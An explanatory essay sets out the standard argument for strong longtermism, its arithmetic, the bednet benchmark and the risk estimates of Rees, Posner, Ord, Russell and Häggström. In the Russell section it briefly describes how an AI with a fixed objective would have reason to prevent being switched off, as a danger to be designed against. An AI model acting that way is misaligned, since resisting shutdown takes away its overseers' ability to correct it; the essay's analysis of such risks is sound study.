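# The standard argument for strong longtermism from technological existential risk: its premises, its evidence and its limits

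## What is the standard argument for strong longtermism?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that humanity's long-run future deserves far more weight in present decisions than it usually gets. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the "most important feature" of anything we do today is its impact on the far future. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares humanity to an imprudent teenager. A teenager's choice of what to study matters mostly for its effect on the rest of their life, and far less for how much they enjoy the next few years.

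The argument goes back to "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where Nick Bostrom reasoned from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, to the conclusion that we should maximise the chance that humanity ultimately settles space. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions and held that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for the "general trajectory" of our descendants over the coming millions, billions or trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) then made the argument more rigorous and tried to show that it holds on many moral views besides utilitarianism. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney reduced it to five steps and called it the "standard argument". The last two papers are also chapters of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves,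 Barrett and Thorstad, but the wording and figures below come from the working papers.

### The concepts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another irreversible outcome about as bad. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation recovered.

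Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. It is technological when it comes from advanced technology, including technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, a virus engineered to be both highly contagious and highly lethal is a technological existential risk, while a large asteroid on course for Earth is a natural one.

Expected value is the average of the possible values of an option, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million people saves 100 lives in expectation, the same as saving 100 people for certain. Many people are reluctant to accept that equivalence, and much of the dispute over longtermism is about whether they are right.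 Expected value is assessed using the information available at the time of the decision. An astronomer who searches the sky for dangerous asteroids and finds none has saved nobody, but the search still had expected value beforehand. Philosophers call this *ex ante* value, and every claim in the standard argument is about value of this kind.

The far future is everything from about 100 years after the decision onwards. A benefit counts as far-future if people enjoy it after that point, even if the danger itself is much closer. Suppose a treaty signed in 2026 prevents a war in 2060 that would have killed everyone. The years of life that people alive in 2060 then enjoy before 2126 are a near-future benefit. Everything good that happens to anyone after 2126 because humanity survived is a far-future benefit.

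### The five steps

Greaves and Tarsney's argument runs in this order.

1. Technological existential risks are at worryingly high levels. The areas of concern include nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. For the first time in history, people are creating technologies that could destroy humanity's entire future.
2. Society can significantly reduce these risks. It could do more to avoid conflict between great powers, to develop technical safety tools for AI, to prepare for pandemics and to regulate dangerous technologies. Philanthropists can pay for such work, talented people can make a career of it, and policymakers can fund it or pass the rules.
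3. The stakes are enormous. An existential catastrophe would cost the present generation its future and would also cost humanity everything after that, which might have gone on for millions or billions of years. Even a tiny reduction in the risk therefore has enormous expected value.
4. These stakes lie mainly in the far future. Greaves and Tarsney take 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives, and put only about 10⁸ of them in the next 100 years.
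5. So the expected far-future benefits of reducing technological existential risk are vastly greater than any benefit one could plausibly deliver within the next hundred years. Some other kind of action might be better still, but then most of its benefits would have to lie in the far future too. Either way, the most important actions open to people today matter chiefly for what they do to the far future.

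The figure of 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in the fourth step looks like a slip, because Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births this century. Using ten billion raises the next century's share of all future lives from one part in a hundred million to one part in a million. The argument does not depend on which figure is used.

As an example of the fifth step, suppose, as Greaves and colleagues do, that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. That possibility alone gives 10¹⁴ expected future lives, or 100 trillion. If £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI by 0.001%, the grants would be worth a billion lives in expectation, or one life per pound. On these assumptions, a donation of £10,000 does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while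 the best short-term charities for human beings save roughly 4 lives with the same money. Critics can accept this arithmetic, but the 0.001% is harder to establish, and Greaves and colleagues present it only as a supposition.

The first two of the five steps are empirical claims about the world as it is now, and the rest are mostly arithmetic on the size of the future. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper uses only two premises, that the expected number of future lives is vast and that we can predictably and effectively improve the far future. A high level of risk is not a separate premise in that version. The level of risk still matters because it limits how much anyone can achieve, since nobody can take one in a million off a risk that is only one in a billion.

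Greaves and Tarsney assume these premises rather than defend them, because they are asking what would follow if the argument were correct. They say they are not certain of the premises and call their presentation of the argument rough.

### The more careful version

"Most important feature" is a vague phrase, and Greaves and MacAskill replace it with something one can check. Their main thesis is axiological, which means that it concerns how good our options are; they argue separately for a deontic thesis, about what we ought to do. Axiological strong longtermism has two clauses, and both concern the most important decision situations that people face today:

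- (i) An option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future.
- (ii) An option can be near-best overall only if its far-future benefits are much larger than its near-future ones.

If clause (i) is true, we can start looking for the near-best options by considering only far-future effects. Clause (ii) concerns where the value of those options comes from. Neither clause implies that near-future benefits are small. Saving a child from malaria is a large benefit by ordinary standards, and the claim is only that other available benefits are many times larger.

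Greaves and MacAskill have three decision situations in mind: a society deciding how to spend money with no restriction on the cause, an individual deciding the same thing, and an individual choosing a career. They regard these as the most important decision situations, so the thesis can be true even if both clauses are false in all others. They measure benefits against a status quo in which the money or time is wasted.

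The argument for the two clauses relies on an intermediate claim, the benefit ratio claim. It holds that the best far-future benefits attainable without net near-future harm are many times greater than the best attainable near-future benefits. If F is the first quantity and N is the second, the claim is that F is at least n times N, for some large number n.

Both clauses follow from this by a short proof. Some option delivers F in the far future and does no net harm before then, so the best option overall is worth at least F. An option is near-best if it delivers at least 90% of the best total available, so any near-best option is worth at least 0.9F in total. N is the most that any option delivers in the near future, so a near-best option must deliver at least 0.9F − N in the far future.

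Substituting F ≥ nN gives clause (ii). The far-future part is at least (0.9n − 1) times N, and so at least (0.9n − 1) times the option's own near-future benefit. With n = 10, that is 8 times. For clause (i), the same inequality can be written as N ≤ F/n, so the far-future part is at least (0.9 − 1/n) times F, or 80% of F when n = 10. If options that do net near-future harm have been removed first, F is the highest far-future benefit of any remaining option, and clause (i) holds in the sense that a near-best option achieves at least 80% of that benefit.

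Here is a case with three options and invented figures, in expected lives saved for the same sum of money.

| Option | Near future | Far future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Safety research | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 100 | 800 | 900 |

N is 100 and F is 1,000, so the benefit ratio claim holds with n = 10. The best total is 1,000, and an option needs 900 to count as near-best. Safety research and pandemic preparedness both qualify, and bednets do not. Preparedness only just qualifies, even though it does as much near-future good as any option can. Its far-future benefit is exactly 80% of the maximum and exactly 8 times its near-future benefit. Those are the two limits in the proof, so neither can be tightened.

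Without the condition about near-future harm, clause (i) could fail. For example, a fourth option might lose 1,500 lives in the present generation and gain 2,500 in the far future, also for a net total of 1,000. Safety research would still be as good as any option overall, but it would achieve only 40% of the highest far-future benefit on the list. Clause (i) would then fail, though clause (ii) would still hold. Greaves and MacAskill regard removing such options as innocuous in the context of their argument. That seems fair, since the options they recommend, such as asteroid detection and AI safety research, do not work by harming people now.

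The proof assumes that the value of an option is the sum of its near-future value and its far-future value. Greaves and MacAskill also initially evaluate options by expected value and total welfare. They consider these assumptions convenient but not essential, except possibly in how they treat very small probabilities. Given the assumptions, little in the proof is open to dispute. It turns a philosophical thesis into a comparison between two quantities, each of which must be estimated.

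### The bednet benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets for N. They follow the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimates that distributing long-lasting insecticide-treated nets in malarial regions saves a life for around $4,000 on average. Each $100 therefore saves about 0.025 lives.

A net costs only about $5, but averting one death costs about $4,500 because most nets protect people who would have survived without them. GiveWell (2021) explained this with a grant for nets in Guinea. There, $4,500 bought about 1,000 nets, of which people used about 795, protecting 1,431 people. In a group of that size, about 12 people would die each year from all causes without nets, and about 11.4 with them. The nets last 2.1 years on average, so they avert about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell reduces this to one because the donation leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

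The figure has changed only a little since 2021. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* page now gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved by nets for grants from 2022 to 2024, or 0.018 lives per $100. The newest large grant looks cheaper. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100.

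Greaves and MacAskill call the bednet benchmark a rough upper bound on what money can do in the near future. By GiveWell's own averages, though, vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500, which already beats bednets. A more speculative near-term project might do better still. Campaigns for farmed animals might too, but Greaves and MacAskill leave them aside to avoid comparisons between species. In the AI example above, the far-future option is 2,500 times better than bednets, so it would still be 25 times better than a near-term charity that beat bednets by a factor of a hundred. But if the 0.001% in that example were a thousand times too high, the far-future option would be only 2.5 times better than bednets, and "many times greater" would no longer be true. Errors on the far-future side are therefore the larger concern, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves list their cost-effectiveness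 numbers among the weakest points in their case.

They also assume that the benefits of bednets grow in proportion to spending, even for very large sums, which is doubtful. GiveWell (2021) gives a hypothetical case in which the first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives at $8,000 each. The funder Coefficient Giving has just promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, and Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that more funding lowers what the marginal dollar achieves. For large sums, 0.025 lives per $100 therefore overstates what bednets achieve, and correcting it would strengthen the longtermist argument. But returns to risk reduction presumably fall as spending rises too, so it is hard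 to say how the ratio would change.

The benchmark also sets how much the longtermist has to show. Ten times 0.025 is 0.25 lives per $100, or 2.5 million lives per billion dollars. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, a billion dollars must lower the probability of extinction by at least one in 40 million to match that. This is a very small reduction, but whether any real programme achieves it is an empirical question.

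### Why one good option is enough

Greaves and MacAskill accept that, for many decisions, nobody can foresee the effects a thousand years on. The general worry, which they call the washing-out hypothesis, is that the expected differences between options shrink so fast with time that near-future effects dominate. They reply that F is the benefit of the *best* far-future option, so the benefit ratio claim is true as long as at least one option is good enough. To refute it, a critic would have to show that all attempts to shape the far future are hopeless, not just most of them.

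Greaves and MacAskill make the intractability objection still harder to sustain by counting two indirect options. Society could pay for research into which interventions work, or it could put money into a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. Even if no direct intervention beats bednets on present information, one of these might. A critic would therefore have to hold both that nothing available now has more than a negligible effect on the far future's expected value and that it is nearly certain that no option with a larger effect will appear later or be found through research. This is a fair point, but the indirect options also have conditions. Research helps only if it is likely to find something and if later governments or philanthropists act on the results. Someone who doubts that good interventions exist will have similar doubts about paying to look for them. A fund helps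 only if its future managers do not misuse it, a risk that Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge.

An existence proof does not show which option is best. Reducing technological existential risk may not be the best, but the conclusion does not require it to be. Suppose an option x is worth more in total than F. Its near-future benefit is at most N, which is at most a tenth of F if n = 10, so its far-future effects must be worth more than 90% of F. Any option that beats the best far-future option therefore does so mainly through its own far-future effects, as Greaves and Tarsney assert in their fifth step.

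The rival could even be bednets. The figure of 0.025 lives per $100 leaves out the effects of saving children from malaria on later centuries, and Greaves and MacAskill say their argument doesn't rule out that distributing nets might be the best way to improve the far future. Strong longtermism would still be true in that case, but the main reason for buying nets would be their effect on people in the far future. They think this is unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the programme that evaluators chose for saving lives now were also the best one for the far future.

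## What do Rees, Posner, Ord and Russell actually claim?

The first premise is that technological existential risks are worryingly high. Greaves and Tarsney cite five books in support: Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003), Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Olle Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). All five authors want people to take these dangers more seriously, but they make quite different claims, and only Ord gives an overall probability of existential catastrophe.

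### Rees on the survival of civilisation

Rees, a British cosmologist, wrote in *Our Final Century* that our present civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. His estimate covers any collapse of civilisation, including one caused by extinction. The chance of extinction itself could be one in three or one in a thousand without contradicting him. If the survivors of a collapse rebuilt within a few centuries, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe.

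The figure is Rees's personal judgement after surveying the hazards. His foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), gives the main reasoning. A boiler explosion in the early days of steam was horrible, but the harm it could do was limited. In a closely connected world, some new technologies have no such limit, and they also give small groups and individuals far more power. Rees expected millions of people to gain access to expertise in biotechnology, and he feared that a single fanatic with "the mindset of an arsonist" might then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

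The more people who are able to make a pandemic virus, the higher the chance that one of them releases it. To use invented figures, if a million people could make one, and each had a one in a hundred million chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release would be about 1% a year and 63% over a century.

Rees made a public bet on a smaller event of this kind: that a single incident of bioterror or "bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), sets out both sides. Pinker thought that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought the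 odds are against any extreme and specific type of event that has never happened before. Rees replied that rare, extreme events dominate the overall risk, so a long run of good years proves little.

Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but the bet excludes natural pandemics, so the result depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men agreed to wait for better evidence. In June 2021 they wrote that the bet might never be settled. In February 2024 Ord judged, in *The Precipice Revisited*, that credible investigations were about evenly split.

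Even if Rees clearly won his bet, that would be weak evidence about extinction, because a million casualties is only about one person in 8,000. Covid-19 caused many times more, and Ord does not count it as an existential risk. The bet's outcome is better evidence about whether laboratory accidents and attacks can do great damage at all.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Posner, who was a federal appeals judge when he wrote *Catastrophe*, is a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. He concentrates on four risks: asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. That was a reasonable view in 2004, but it means his book does not support the premise for AI.

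Some of Posner's worst cases also would not be existential catastrophes. In his calculations, a bioterrorist attack kills 100 million Americans, and abrupt climate change permanently lowers world output by 20%.

In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) extends ordinary cost-benefit analysis to events whose probability nobody knows. He starts with an easy case, a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That is 2,500 deaths a year on average, so anything that prevents a large share of them at moderate cost is worth buying. He values lives in money by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the implied value of their life is $7 million.

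When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, Posner works out what probability current spending implies, a method he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. The expected loss is the probability P times the loss L, so he sets this equal to current spending C and solves for P = C/L. If independent estimates of the probability are much higher, society may be spending too little. In the mid-2000s, for example, the US government spent about $2 billion a year on preventing bioterrorism. Posner puts the cost of his worst-case attack at $1 quadrillion, so the implied probability is 1 in 500,000 a year. He says he does not know the true probability, but this figure seems too low to him.

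One problem with this calculation is deciding which spending to count. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that intelligence work, military action against terrorists and medical research also protect people from engineered diseases, and guessed that the implied probability was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The objection is right in principle, but with a loss of $1 quadrillion, relevant spending would have to be between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, which seems high.

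The other problem is that the formula compares totals, while the best budget depends on how much an extra dollar would reduce the expected loss. Suppose, as Parson does, that spending E lowers the probability to P = kE^(−α), where α measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. Minimising the sum of spending and expected loss, E + PL, gives E = αPL. E/L then equals αP, so Posner's formula gives the true probability only if α is 1. If α is 0.1, doubling the budget lowers the risk by only about 7%, and the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss. Posner knows about this problem and calls his result "just a clue". Parson would tolerate the formula for comparing numbers that are many orders of magnitude apart.

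More basically, C/L cannot show that a risk is high, as the first premise requires, because it depends only on the budget and the size of the loss. Evidence of high risk has to come from elsewhere, and for bioterrorism Posner offers mainly his impression that 1 in 500,000 is too low.

### The collider calculation

Posner's most striking example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that converts the matter it touches into more of the same. In the worst case, this would turn the Earth into a dense sphere about 100 metres across.

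In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Posner assumes that the collider costs $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run for ten years. His "wild guess" is that its benefits are worth $250 million a year. He puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and the probability of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected cost of the risk is $60 million a year.

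Without discounting, the project breaks even, because ten years of benefits are worth $2.5 billion and construction, operation and risk together cost the same amount. With the 3% discount rate that Parson reports, it makes a loss, because the construction cost comes before the benefits.

| Item | Per year ($ million) | Ten years, discounted at 3% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 250 | 2,133 |
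| Construction | – | −600 |
| Operation | −130 | −1,109 |
| Risk of extinction | −60 | −512 |
| Net | | −88 |

Without the risk, the project's benefits would exceed its costs by about $424 million. On these figures, the collider needs benefits of about $200 million a year to cover its ordinary costs and about $260 million to cover the risk as well. The risk changes the decision only if the annual benefits are between those two numbers, as they are in Posner's wild guess.

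The probability is just as uncertain. Two teams of physicists had put upper limits on it, partly by noting that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Posner's 1 in 10 million is a compromise between their figures. But an upper limit is the highest probability that the evidence allows, and the true probability may be far lower. When The Harvard Crimson asked high-energy physicists at Harvard about Posner's calculation, they rejected it, and one described the risk as zero for all practical purposes. Using the lower of the two limits, about 1 in 500 million a year, reduces the expected cost of the risk to $1.2 million a year, and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test.

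Still, Posner was right to ask for more than a small probability. Kent (2002), a physicist at Cambridge, argued that the limits from astronomical evidence were not reassuring on their own once expressed as expected deaths. The lower of these limits on the risk is about 1 in 50 million over ten years. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, that is 120 expected deaths, which few laboratories would accept for an experiment. The case for safety therefore depends on the theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets cannot form.

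Posner's $600 trillion estimate relies little on the far future. He takes six billion deaths, doubles the number to allow for future people who would never live, and values each life at $50,000. He uses this very low value because he thinks people care much less about each unit of risk once the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. It also has the odd consequence that losing a quarter of humanity is five times as costly as losing all of it. An asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would have a probability above one in a million, so Posner values those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

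The doubling makes an even larger difference. It adds six billion future lives, while Greaves and Tarsney's lower-end estimate is 10¹⁶, more than a million times as many. Even at $50,000 each, 10¹⁶ lives are worth $5 × 10²⁰, so a risk of 1 in 500 million a year would cost $1 trillion a year. That is 4,000 times the collider's supposed benefits, although the collider passed easily before at the same probability. Posner never uses numbers this large, and his conclusion that society neglects catastrophic risks doesn't depend on them.

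Posner considers how much weight later generations should get. At a discount rate of 4%, a cost of $1 a year for ever is worth $25 today, the same as 25 years of undiscounted costs. At 1% it is worth $100, the same as a century of undiscounted costs. Posner suggests that one could defend the lower rate as equal concern for everyone living this century. He adds that most people also care somewhat about the survival of civilisation in later centuries, and that we are grateful the Romans did not exterminate humanity when their empire was collapsing. But he doesn't turn this concern into a sum over all future lives.

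### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimates the risk that the premise is about, giving his probabilities of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
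| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage to the environment apart from climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All human-caused risks** | **1 in 6** |
| Eruption of a supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Impact of an asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Explosion of a nearby star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

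"Unaligned" AI here means AI whose goals conflict with human values. If the rows are treated as independent, they combine to about 18%, close to one in six. AI contributes most of this. Without it, the total would be about 1 in 11, and if the true AI risk were half Ord's estimate, the total would be between 1 in 7 and 1 in 8. A large part of the total also comes from dangers that the table doesn't identify. The rows for unforeseen and other human-caused risks add up to about 5%, more than engineered pandemics and far more than nuclear war.

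Ord can estimate natural risk from humanity's long record of survival, which is about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. If it were 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be about 82%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence that the natural risk is low, although we can't work out the exact figure from it.

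Technologies that are only decades old or do not exist yet have no comparable record, so the human-caused rows depend on Ord's judgement of the science, the arguments and expert opinion. For AI, he starts from a roughly even chance that people will build systems this century that outperform humans at almost every task. His 1 in 10 then implies about a 1-in-5 chance of catastrophe if they do. His figure for nuclear war is low partly because, as he explains in *The Precipice Revisited*, scientists know of no way in which a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction.

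Ord warns that the numbers are not completely objective, and that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this warning and adds that readers may become too attached to the numbers anyway. Accuracy to an order of magnitude still allows a wide range, since a true total within a factor of three of Ord's in either direction could be anywhere from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2.

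The estimates also allow for the efforts that Ord expects people to make. He put the risk at one in six with those efforts, and at about one in three if humanity carried on as usual. This matters to anyone using the one-in-six figure to calculate what additional work could achieve, because it already includes some of the benefit of future work.

In a talk in February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the rows but gave no new numbers. He had rounded the original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not think any of them had changed by that much.

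- **Climate change: down.** Emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord separates the two changes: lower emissions reduce the danger itself, while the narrower range is evidence that it was smaller all along.
- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and a funder that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.
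- **Pandemics: no clear direction.** Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. But researchers had produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.
- **AI: no clear direction.** Competition between the largest technology companies had made the danger worse, while governments had begun to take it seriously. Ord thought that the change from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects.

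He suggested that language models' abilities might level off near the human level because they learn from human writing. That has not happened, so this reason for optimism is now weaker.

### Russell and Häggström

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* that the usual way of designing AI is dangerous if it succeeds. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and design the machine to achieve it as well as possible. But people can rarely state everything they care about, and a very capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. For example, a system told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible might give people tumours to run more trials.

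Correcting the mistake later may be impossible. A machine can't achieve its objective after someone has switched it off, so almost any fixed objective gives it a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want, and he illustrates it with a calculation. A robot is considering a plan whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. If it acts at once, the expected value is +10, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it first lets the owner decide, she stops the plan when its value is negative, which is 40% of the time, and otherwise allows it, with an average value of +30. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 30, or +18, so the robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off. A robot that was already certain of the plan's value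 would gain nothing by waiting.

*Human Compatible* explains how a catastrophe could happen but gives no probability of one. To get one, a reader would need to estimate how likely it is that people will build sufficiently capable machines, that those machines will pursue fixed objectives, and that no one will correct them in time.

Ord's talk raises a difficulty with the second of these. Language models are not inherently agents pursuing a goal. Ord also notes that Russell correctly predicted that AI systems would learn about human values by reading vast amounts of text, and concludes that the remaining problem is to make the systems care about those values. Developers do turn language models into agents, so this changes Russell's argument more than it refutes it.

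Russell still argues without giving an estimate of his own. In October 2025 he signed a call from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He defended the call by pointing out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, argues more broadly in *Here Be Dragons* that scientific progress can do great harm as well as good, so people should think about where it is leading before they speed it up. He covers AI, nanotechnology, human enhancement and other fields, and gives no overall probability of catastrophe. He discusses the value of the far future but is uneasy about reasoning from it. He imagines a US president who learns that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of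 destroying humanity, and who could use this reasoning to justify a nuclear attack on the whole country.

### How the claims compare

| Book | Outcome | Period | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Century* | Collapse of civilisation | To 2100 | Personal judgement | At least 50% |
| *Catastrophe* | From a 20% loss of output to extinction | Mostly per year | Cost-benefit analysis | Separate figures for some risks, such as 1 in 10 million for the collider |
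| *Here Be Dragons* | Harm from new technology, up to extinction | No fixed period | Survey of science and arguments | None overall |
| *Human Compatible* | Loss of control over AI | No fixed period | Argument about how machines pursue objectives | None |
| *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | Survival record for natural risks, judgement for the rest | 1 in 6 |

Rees's 50% chance of collapse is compatible with Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe. For example, the first would give the second if one collapse in three were irreversible. Posner's collider risk of 1 in 10 million a year is about 1 in 100,000 over a century, and Ord's total is about 17,000 times higher.

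Ord argues most directly from the far future, although he also appeals to the interests of people alive today and to what we owe to past generations. Häggström takes the far future seriously but distrusts some conclusions that seem to follow from it. Rees mentions in his 2008 foreword that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, but only as "an extra motive for concern". He later wrote in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* that this is the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere. Posner allows for one extra generation's worth of lives, and Russell's argument would be just as worrying if humanity had only a few centuries left.

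Most of these authors had other reasons for concern, but that doesn't affect the first premise, which is only about probability. It matters more that Ord's table gives the only overall estimate for the outcome the premise is about, and that the table's largest entries are one person's judgements from 2020.

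## How high are the risks on present evidence?

Ord could base his figures for natural risks on humanity's survival record, which he and two colleagues had already analysed. Readers can now compare his judgements about human-caused risks with surveys, a forecasting tournament and several years of new evidence about the technologies.

### The natural baseline

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this fact to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If that risk is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They look for the μ at which humans would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Solving e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶ gives μ = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, and they are almost certain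 that the true risk is lower.

A laxer standard, a probability of one in ten, gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's figure for all natural risks, 1 in 10,000 a century, is just below that.

Only survivors can look back at their own record, so a long record may be weak evidence that the risk was low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this bias by supposing that early humans needed some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their past, and that the step had a small, constant chance of happening each year. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that reached the step would have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. Our history is long, which is evidence against such a high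 extinction rate. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step was.

The correction is larger only if the step takes close to 200,000 years, with practically no chance of happening sooner. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. Their limits also fit other evidence. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about one mass extinction every 30 million years.

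The limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or fallen. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans lacked, so a natural event might do more harm today. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times for natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of extinction.

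The same method puts only a weak limit on the risk from new technologies. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the annual risk of extinction had been 2.8% (about 1 in 35) throughout, we would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, so on the laxer standard the record excludes only risks higher than that. There is no record for AI that can outperform people at most tasks.

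Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-caused risks are higher than natural ones, and they illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. But this comparison depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is only an assumption.

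### What experts and forecasters estimate

Without a survival record to infer the risks from, researchers have mostly asked people to estimate them. The table gives the main results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

| Respondents | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% |
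| Experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 from AI | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 from AI | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
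| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the oldest estimates, from an informal questionnaire at a conference on catastrophic risk. Participants put the risk at 5% each for molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, 2% for engineered pandemics and 1% for nuclear war. Ord's table, twelve years later, has no separate row for nanotechnology, so expert opinion about future technologies can evidently shift a good deal in that time. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt", and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

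ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that the 19% estimate is close to Ord's one in six. The similarity is not independent confirmation, because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the same Oxford institute.

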